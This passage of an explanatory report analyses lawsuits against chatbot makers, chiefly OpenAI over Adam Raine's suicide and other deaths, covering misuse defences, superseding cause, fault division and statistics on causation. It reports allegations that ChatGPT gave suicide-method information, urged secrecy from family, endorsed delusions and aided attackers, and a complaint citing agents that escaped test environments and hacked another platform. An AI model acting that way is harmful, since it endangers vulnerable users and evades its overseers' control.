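Other plaintiffs are bystanders or their families. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Adams's son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reported seven suits by families of the victims. The families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI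 execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports thirty more complaints that September from people who were at the school.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 California state suits against OpenAI, a process similar to federal multidistrict litigation. Adam Raine's father opposed the petition. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful death cases, but National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says some plaintiffs allege psychological harm to themselves. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number of coordinated suits at 33 by December 1.

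In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over a man who had killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the overlapping state cases against OpenAI would not resolve every claim in the federal one. Seeborg decided whether the federal and state cases could proceed at the same time, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

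One recent claim closely resembles Vance's invented one. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If the chat logs show this schedule, the parents will have much more direct evidence than Vance, whose app only sympathised with her wish to stop.

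States have also sued OpenAI, including Florida in June 2026 and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. The states cite the age ratings the company gave its app and an unfulfilled pledge to use more of its computing power for safety research. Iowa makes a separate claim about tests of autonomous agents. A state that sues over deceptive advertising generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's death, so an injured user's own conduct matters much less.

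As far as press reports show, no jury had decided any of these cases by the start of December 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, OpenAI mainly argues in the coordinated suits that ChatGPT is a service and therefore falls outside product liability law. If the court agrees, the families could still sue for negligence.

This argument and the speech defence fall outside the four reframings because they do not dispute what a family says happened. But if either one ends a case early, the public never learns whether the family was right.

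Plaintiffs' lawyers use strategic framing too. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, announced three of its October suits under a quotation saying that OpenAI "is allowed to talk to children". One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count suggests an obsessive conversation, but a reader would need the full logs to know whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to the subject.

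### A suit without an injured user

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. One of the nonprofits, Public Citizen, helped expose the tobacco industry's support for local tort reform groups.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not notice for days. The complaint also relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The plaintiffs also cite a document that Anthropic filed that week for its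 planned share sale. According to them, it says the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the plaintiffs as alarmists. But an executive's estimate of future danger is weak evidence that a particular model has already hurt someone. The groups also have to show they were entitled to sue, because California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. They answer that AI risks forced them to divert resources from other work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The companies did not immediately comment.

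Two of the reframings would be hard to use against this suit, because no user made a mistake and the plaintiffs are asking for a court order instead of damages.

### Sympathy, repairs and settlements

Companies have usually treated deaths as serious. Character.AI said it was heartbroken when Garcia sued, and OpenAI expressed its deepest sympathies to the Raines. Such statements carry little legal risk. California law, for example, generally prevents plaintiffs from using an expression of sympathy after an accident as proof of fault, but it does not protect an admission of fault. A company can therefore be sincerely sorry about a death and still have a legal reason not to discuss its cause.

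Changes to the products are stronger evidence that companies took the complaints seriously. Popchanovska and colleagues report that Character.AI hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy, and that OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to personal problems and added reminders to take breaks. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, giving up part of its business before any of the families' lawsuits had ended. Pi and colleagues attribute the decision to press and regulatory pressure, which is plausible, but a company can respond to pressure and also believe the change is right.

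A company that repairs its product is not always admitting that the product was defective. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix dangerous products. California makes an exception for strict product liability claims. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product therefore also affects whether jurors there could hear about OpenAI's later safety changes as evidence of a defect.

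The settlements with the Character.AI families are harder to interpret. They resolved the families' claims without a trial, kept much of the evidence private, and ended the case in which a court might have decided whether chatbot output is speech. The terms are secret, so they cannot show whether the companies feared losing, wanted to spare the families a trial, or wanted to avoid further legal fees.

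Companies often blame the injured person when they have to answer a complaint in court. OpenAI argued in November 2025 that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. A company can't make this argument about Suzanne Adams or the Tumbler Ridge victims, since nobody claims that they misused anything. The obvious alternative is to blame the killer, which may be a good defence and does not disparage the person suing.

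AI companies now find it harder to claim that an injury is an isolated accident. Duskwell's spokesman could call Vance's suit the only one, but OpenAI faces 33 coordinated suits, 37 complaints over Tumbler Ridge and nine from states. These are counts of lawsuits, though, and many of the suits share lawyers or concern the same event.

### Attacks on motive

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request intentional harassment. In its statement to reporters, OpenAI described its protections for teenagers but did not explain why it wanted the names.

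OpenAI may have had a legal reason for the request. The company disputes what caused Adam's death, and friends and relatives might know about other troubles in his life. Eulogies might also describe his relationship with his parents, which affects damages in a wrongful death case. Defence lawyers often draft broad requests and expect the other side to object, and a judge can narrow them. But even if OpenAI's lawyers didn't intend it, a mourner who hears about such a request may reasonably fear a subpoena, and a family thinking of suing may decide not to.

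OpenAI also sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It issued them in its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home and that OpenAI was demanding his private messages about a California AI safety bill, which Encode supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

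Kwon's question about money was legitimate. Critics of tort reform asked the same question about Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse, and the answer mattered. His explanation is less convincing for the request for messages about a state bill, which have little obvious connection with Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". The dispute did not involve people who say ChatGPT injured them, but groups like those subpoenaed help such people find lawyers and publicity.

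Political attacks have also focused on advocates and rivals. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, using a mocking term for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. That October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would favour it, which the company denied. This accusation is a version of the money reframing aimed at a company worth billions of dollars, and it would make little sense against the parents of a dead teenager.

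The older complaint about greedy lawyers comes mainly from the industry's allies, such as Calvert, who pointed to law firms building practices around AI and suicide. The complaint is less persuasive when states sue. Florida's attorney general is a Republican, and so are seven of the eight who sued in October, although their party led the 1990s campaign to limit lawsuits. Their suits suggest that distrust of technology companies now competes with distrust of people who sue. The suits do not show that the claims are true, since an elected official can gain votes by suing an unpopular company.

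The public record shows what OpenAI requested and how it explained some of those requests, but not whether anyone at the company hoped to frighten families or critics. In the tobacco case, Keith Teel's memo settled a similar question because he wrote that the industry's role had to stay hidden. Without such a document or testimony from someone involved, the request for mourners' names could be either intimidation or ordinary, if insensitive, legal work.

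## Whether the user's own conduct explains the harm

A reader can ask what an argument about the injured person would prove if it were true, even without a document that reveals the company's motive. OpenAI's defence against the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents is a good example because it combines several such arguments and both sides rely on the same chat logs. The suit is one of 33 that a California court has coordinated, and no jury has heard it.

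### The Raines' allegations and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. In the *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine), his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a farewell note. They call his death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and blame the product's design, including its memory for personal details, its humanlike warmth and its tendency to agree with users.

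The Raines' most specific allegations concern OpenAI's written instructions for the model. ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm. The Raines say that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and to stay in the conversation, though without encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care with it. According to the Raines, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and ten times as many of his messages contained self-harm language.

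OpenAI could have had a good reason for the first change, since a flat refusal may leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. The rise after the second change is some evidence that the change caused it, but a worsening illness could have produced the same pattern.

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025. According to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, the company claimed that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Its lawyers wrote that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT. They said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, and that he had described reaching out to people who ignored him. TechSpot reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam said his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that a higher dose of a medication had made him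 worse.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The terms require a parent's consent for users under 18, according to Particle's news summary, *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. OpenAI said in a public statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that its court answer included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances, and that the family had quoted "selective portions" of chats that needed more context.

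Most of the anger was about one sentence, in which OpenAI's lawyers attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Futurism quotes its opening words, "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", which make it a fallback in case the court rejects OpenAI's main position that ChatGPT was not a cause. Lawyers routinely plead such alternatives. TechSpot dropped the opening and reported that the company blamed the death on "improper use", so OpenAI's position also lost a qualification when it was reported. Even as a fallback, though, the lawyers were blaming a dead teenager "in whole or in part". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

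### Misuse that a maker should expect

In California, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. The court then treats the misuse as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce an award. The law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) lists foreseeable misuse among the main theories that early AI suits are testing.

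OpenAI's defence is weakest where it calls Adam's use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable". OpenAI forbade users to ask about self-harm, so it must have expected that some would, and it had written instructions for those conversations before Adam died.

Two admissions OpenAI made after Adam's death are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. After the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). That October, it estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent, a figure PolitiFact cites. To use these statements against OpenAI, the Raines would need test results or internal messages showing that the company knew of these problems before Adam died.

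The automatic warnings are better evidence, because OpenAI's systems produced them while Adam was alive. The Raines say those systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, perhaps the most startling allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI could detect such a crisis and failed to intervene. A software flag does not mean that an employee knew, and having people read every flagged chat would invade users' privacy and raise many false alarms. But the Raines' design claim doesn't require a human reader, because they can argue that the software should have responded differently to its own flags.

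A narrower version of OpenAI's misuse argument is that Adam got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as inventing a fictional character. The strength of this argument depends on the order of the messages. It is fairly strong if he kept up a convincing fiction from the start. But if the excuse still worked after he had told ChatGPT about a suicide attempt, the same messages would be evidence of a poor safeguard.

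### Suicide as an intervening cause

An intervening cause is a later act that contributes to the harm. Courts call it "superseding" when they decide it breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the injury, which ends the claim. Many American courts have treated suicide as a superseding cause.

The law firm Dechert (2024) explains the courts' reasoning in suits against Amazon over a toxic chemical that people bought on its website and used to end their lives. A Washington State appeals court ruled that there is no general duty to protect others from self-inflicted harm, and that an intentional suicide breaks the causal chain. In a similar case, a federal judge said that better warnings would have made no difference, because the buyers chose the product for its known danger.

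In February 2026, the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed the state ruling in *Scott v. Amazon.com*, a suit over four deaths. In an opinion by Justice Whitener, the court held that suicide did not automatically defeat the claims and that Amazon had a duty of reasonable care in selling the chemical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Stop Reinstated Teen Suicide Substance Claims* (2026). *Wash. Justices Say Amazon Must Face Chemical Suicide Suits* (Riley, 2026) describes this as a duty to avoid exposing shoppers to foreseeable harm. Halverson (2026) reports that 28 families have sued Amazon over the chemical since 2022. The ruling lets the plaintiffs in *Scott* try to prove their case, but a jury could still find that Amazon was careful enough.

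Amazon had argued that it did not know these buyers were likely to use the chemical for suicide. The Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Amazon collects enough data on its customers to predict how they will use products (EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*). This argument is stronger against a chatbot company, because users often tell a chatbot their purpose, while a retailer has to infer it from searches and purchases. The federal judge's point about warnings is also harder to apply to Adam, who started using ChatGPT for help with geometry and chemistry.

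The Washington decision does not bind California courts. Under *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California appeals court decision, careless defendants can be liable for a suicide if their carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have controlled it. OpenAI could cite evidence of planning as a sign of control. It could also cite a 1988 California Supreme Court ruling that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professional help. But the Raines allege more than a failure to help. They say ChatGPT made their son's condition worse and assisted his suicide.

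If the claim survives these rules, the Raines must still prove causation. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* explains that California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. An existing illness and a chatbot's replies can both be substantial factors. A recent California law, AB 316, bars OpenAI from arguing that ChatGPT caused the harm autonomously, but OpenAI can still make ordinary arguments about causation and the user's fault.

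### Vulnerable users and children

A defendant who wrongfully injures someone is liable for the full harm, even if an existing vulnerability made it worse. The usual teaching case is *Vosburg v. Putney*, decided in Wisconsin in 1891. An 11-year-old boy lightly kicked a 14-year-old classmate on the shin. The classmate had previously injured that leg, and he permanently lost the use of it. The court held the kicker responsible for all the damage, although a healthy boy would hardly have noticed the kick.

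The rule is relevant to many chatbot suits. In July 2026, for example, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI cannot defeat that claim just by showing that a healthier user would not have been harmed.

The rule concerns how much a wrongdoer owes, so the claimant must first prove that the company did something wrong and that this contributed to the injury. The rule also does not make a company pay for harm that the illness would have caused anyway. If Vance's epilepsy would have caused the same fall that month even with her pills, Duskwell would owe her nothing for it.

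Jurors judge a child's carelessness against what they would expect of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so they may excuse a 12-year-old entirely but assign a 16-year-old a substantial share of the fault. A minor can usually cancel a contract, which makes terms of service a weaker defence. A company that knows teenagers use its product should also expect them to act impulsively and misjudge risk. But the family still has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, whether the user was 16 or 40.

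### How blame divides an award

Suppose a California jury finds that the parents of a 16-year-old who died suffered $6 million in damages, all for the loss of his companionship. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of this kind of damages.

| | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| The teenager's share | 25% | 60% |
| Other people's share | 0% | 15% |
| The company's share | 75% | 25% |
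| The company pays | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |

In the second division, jurors would place most of the blame on the boy, but the company would still owe a reduced award of $1.5 million. Liebeck's 20 percent share of the blame reduced her award in the same way. California sets no limit on how much of the blame a plaintiff can bear and still recover damages. Many other states would award the parents nothing, because the boy's share is more than half. To owe nothing in California, the company would have to persuade jurors that it did nothing wrong or that its conduct was not a cause of the harm.

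The arithmetic also gives OpenAI a legal reason to say that people ignored Adam's cries for help. In the hypothetical case, the company saves $60,000 for every percentage point of fault that jurors shift to someone else. If jurors blame the parents, the parents recover less.

### Would the point matter if the claimant were wholly sympathetic?

A point about the user's conduct is a fair causal argument, not a personal attack, if it would still help to show what caused the harm or what the company should have done even if the claimant were honest, careful and likeable. If it would persuade only an audience that dislikes the claimant, it depends on prejudice.

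Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would be relevant to specific causation, the question of whether ChatGPT caused this particular death, even if jurors admired him. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a Senate committee that Adam was extremely optimistic until his final weeks. Both could be true, because a teenager can be hopeful about college and hide suicidal thoughts from his parents. Medical records, school records and messages from before September 2024 would show whether his condition had been stable or already getting worse. OpenAI could also check whether self-harm messages became more common among other users with similar histories after it changed ChatGPT's instructions in February 2025.

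The referrals to help are also relevant, since any claimant's case would be weaker if the product had repeatedly sent the user to people who could help. The Raines say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, according to Arshad. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that a *Washington Post* analysis of account data from the family's lawyers found 74 warnings against suicide. That does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure of more than 100, which includes suggestions to contact trusted people. The counts alone prove little, because they do not show whether the advice came at the most dangerous moments or what ChatGPT wrote next. A crisis number followed by help with a suicide plan would be a poor safeguard. Each referral is also evidence that the software had detected the danger.

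An excerpt can mislead whether or not the person in it is likeable, so OpenAI's complaint about missing context is fair. The remedy is the complete, time-stamped transcript. OpenAI first filed the transcripts under seal, which protected Adam's privacy but left the public with two competing summaries. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Some of the alleged replies would be hard to excuse in any context, especially the advice to keep his family from finding out. If the full record shows that ChatGPT usually urged him to tell them, jurors would have to decide how much the exceptions mattered.

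The argument that Adam broke OpenAI's terms mostly fails to explain the harm. Even a model student could break the same clause, and doing so would not change what ChatGPT wrote to him or how its replies affected him. Outside court, the argument mainly makes Adam sound like a rule-breaker. It would be stronger if OpenAI could show that he saw the rule and understood the danger behind it, and that the company enforced it. The evidence for this would be sign-up screens and records of suspended accounts. The rule was a weak safeguard if OpenAI let users break it hundreds of times without consequence.

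OpenAI's claim that people ignored Adam Raine's cries for help is harder to classify. It would matter if someone knew of the danger and could have intervened. But OpenAI relies on what Adam told ChatGPT while he was distressed, which is weak evidence of how his family behaved. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them. Testimony from the people he contacted, and any messages he sent them, would show whether they understood what he was telling them. Without that evidence, the claim makes his parents look neglectful more than it explains his death.

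An argument can pass the test and still be used unfairly. A lawyer can introduce a boy's medical history to explain what caused the harm, then dwell on it for an hour to embarrass his parents.

### The Florida State University shooting

When a user harms strangers, the company can't blame the person suing. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged and helped the gunman. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known his plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has also had to answer a free speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate federal suit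 in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI's argument about foreseeability easily passes the test because it matters even though the victims are wholly sympathetic. Someone else's crime can be a superseding cause, as suicide can, but often is not if it was foreseeable. In Charles Bigbee's phone booth case, the California court left foreseeability to a jury.

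The argument is stronger against the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police or the university than against the claim that it should have designed a safer product. OpenAI could have given a warning only if it knew that this user posed a danger, but to design a safer product it needed only to foresee that some users would seek help with violence. So even if OpenAI knew nothing of the gunman's plan, it could still have to defend ChatGPT's safeguards.

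His chat logs could settle much of this. OpenAI's position is strong if he asked ordinary questions whose purpose became clear only after the attack, and much weaker if he described his intentions. The court would also need to know whether OpenAI's systems flagged his messages, whether an employee saw them and how much time remained to act. The Tumbler Ridge families make a more specific allegation, that OpenAI had already flagged the shooter's account.

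### Violence in a teenager's home

Evidence about a claimant's family can be both relevant and damaging. In September 2026, social media companies and teenagers who say the platforms harmed their mental health argued in a California court about the next bellwether trials. One question was whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*).

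The companies have a legitimate reason to raise violence at home, however sympathetic the plaintiff is. Such violence can cause depression and anxiety, so it is a competing explanation for the injuries that the teenagers blame on social media. Evidence of it could also help the plaintiff, because a company that wrongfully harms a child already made vulnerable by violence is liable for all the harm it causes her, even if a less vulnerable child would have suffered less.

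Jurors who hear about violence in a teenager's home may decide that the family is disreputable, that the parents are suing to shift blame from themselves, or that the child was beyond help. None of these conclusions shows whether the product caused the harm. A teenager may also drop a valid claim to keep lawyers from describing her home in public. California judges can exclude relevant evidence when the risk of undue prejudice substantially outweighs its value, and a judge could also admit the dates and medical effects of the violence but exclude vivid details. Telling jurors to use the evidence only on causation may not be enough, since a judge's warning failed to reduce the bias from publicity in the experiment by Bornstein and colleagues.

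The timing of a girl's symptoms would be the most useful evidence of how much the violence at home explains. The companies have a strong argument if her symptoms began with the violence and did not change when she joined the platform, but a much weaker one if she had been well for two years after the violence ended and became ill only after months of heavy use. A sibling who lived through the same violence but did not use the platform would offer a rough comparison, though siblings can react very differently to the same home.

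## Whether a few deaths among many millions of users show a cause

A chatbot company can accept a family's whole account of a death and still doubt that its product contributed. Suicide and psychosis have many causes and were common long before chatbots existed. With enough users, some will die by suicide every day even if the product affects nobody, and many of them will have used it that week. McDonald's made a different point when it cited one complaint per 24 million cups of coffee, because nobody doubted that the coffee had caused those burns.

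### Expected deaths

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot for a year, and it has no effect on their risk of suicide. At roughly the American rate of 14 per 100,000, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide that year, or some 270 a week. A lawyer who found 100 users who had died by suicide would have found less than 1 percent of the number expected from coincidence alone.

Now suppose the chatbot raises the rate by 1 percent, which adds 140 deaths. National statistics would probably not reveal them. A country of 340 million people with the same suicide rate has about 47,600 suicides a year, so the extra deaths would raise the total by 0.3 percent. Chance alone can move that total by about 200 from year to year, and a recession or a change in how coroners classify deaths can move it much further.

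Given these numbers, neither a list of users who died nor a flat national suicide rate shows whether the chatbot caused any deaths, though people often cite both. The rate could stay flat even if the chatbot caused many suicides. If it caused 300 and prevented 300 others, the total would stay the same.

The calculation assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. The true rate could be lower if many users are teenagers, or higher if people in distress are especially drawn to chatbots. The 1 percent rise is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real effect. The figure of 100 million users is out of date for the largest product. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users worldwide. At the American rate, about 126,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect, and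 a 1 percent rise would add 1,260 deaths. At 9 per 100,000, which is closer to the world average, the figures are 81,000 and 810.

Hayden Miller, a lawyer, responds in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026) that drug overdoses also existed before oxycodone. He is right that a background rate of deaths does not show that a product is harmless. But opioids eventually raised overdose deaths enough to be visible in national statistics, and a chatbot could do real harm without ever having an effect that large.

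The arithmetic that judges applied to Bendectin would work against the families of the 140, because the chatbot would account for only about 1 percent of the 14,140 deaths. If the numbers were the only evidence, any one family's claim would almost certainly be wrong.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

Plaintiffs and reporters often cite OpenAI's own figures as a measure of the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted those shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The last column applies the same shares to 900 million users, although the shares may have changed since.

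| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that its software flags some people wrongly, and when a condition is rare, even a few wrong flags can be a large share of the total. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and the software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 60 of the other 99,900. It would report 150 people, or 0.15 percent of users, and 40 percent of them would have been flagged wrongly.

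Even perfectly accurate figures would measure distress among users, not harm from ChatGPT. They would not distinguish a man who was suicidal before he opened the app from a man who became suicidal because of it, or from a woman who told ChatGPT about her plans and then phoned a friend at its suggestion. To estimate harm, OpenAI would have to know how many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and whether they were better or worse off after the conversation.

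OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The tests rated 91 percent of the new GPT-5 model's replies acceptable, up from 77 percent for the previous version. For other mental health conversations, including some about delusions and mania, the rate rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the 27 percent does not show how the previous version usually performed. The improvement suggests that safer replies were technically possible, which could help a plaintiff with a design claim, but the tests did not measure what happened to any user.

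### How cases reach the public

Cases in the news are an even less reliable guide to how often harm occurs. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles that linked a psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. The articles covered only 36 cases, so counting articles would roughly double the number of cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 concerned a suicide. Of the 45 with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A user who became anxious, lost sleep for a month and then deleted the app would be unlikely to appear in the news.

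Only four of the 71 articles explicitly raised another explanation for what had happened. The evidence was usually chat logs or screenshots, and only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents. The reporters were more careful in their wording. Chung and colleagues found that 33 articles used "alleged" to describe the chatbot's role and only five used "caused".

Incident databases include many of the same stories and can add errors. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. It classifies a Danish study of psychiatric patients as an incident, on the grounds that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides. The Danish researchers had explicitly said that they could not show cause. The OECD cautions that such entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher who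 downloads thousands of them may never see the caution or the original study.

These sources also miss cases that nobody reports, so a database total could be far above or far below the true number of injuries.

### Patients and their records

Clinicians have begun to collect cases more systematically. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them or a relative. Raters with clinical experience found signs of delusions in 102 reports. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide, and about a third mentioned an earlier mental illness.

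Everyone in this sample had come forward to report harm, and nobody checked their accounts against medical records. Morrin and colleagues call their results "preliminary signal detection" and say the results show neither how common such harm is nor what caused it. Case reports alone can expose a dangerous product when the injury is otherwise extremely rare, as thalidomide's limb defects were. Delusions are common enough that 102 cases do not stand out in the same way.

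Hospital records avoid some of this self-selection. In the Danish study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so both numbers are probably too low. Such notes became more frequent over time, but Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of the technology.

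A larger American study followed in October 2026. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients and linked chatbot use to psychosis in 28, or 0.013 percent, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of these cases and had rarely set off new ones. A company can still owe damages for wrongfully worsening an illness.

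The Vanderbilt team also found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is sending her messages may have incorporated a famous product into an illness that began without it. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports another 17 patients with psychosis whose contact with AI seemed neutral.

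Two of the Vanderbilt results that seem to show a cause have other possible explanations. Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that tended to agree with users too readily. But by then many more people were using chatbots, and doctors had more reason to write about such cases. The other result is that 61 percent of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, but the peak years for psychosis to begin are 18 to 21, and 22 percent of Americans that age use AI for mental health advice, according to survey data cited in University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*.

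NIH's *Development and validation of an electronic health record prediction tool* (2020), a grant summary, puts first episodes of psychosis among American adolescents and young adults at about 100,000 a year. If 22 percent of these people also asked chatbots for mental health advice, roughly 22,000 people a year would have a first episode and use chatbots this way, even if chatbots never caused or worsened psychosis. The illness may also lead people to use chatbots. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. She offers this as a reason they are vulnerable to chatbots, but it is equally a reason they would turn to one after becoming ill.

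### Surveys and trials

Surveys can also leave it unclear which came first. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users of AI had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI use might have contributed to their depression, or depressed people might use AI more. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist quoted in Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), expects companies to argue in court that heavy use is a symptom of an illness that AI didn't cause.

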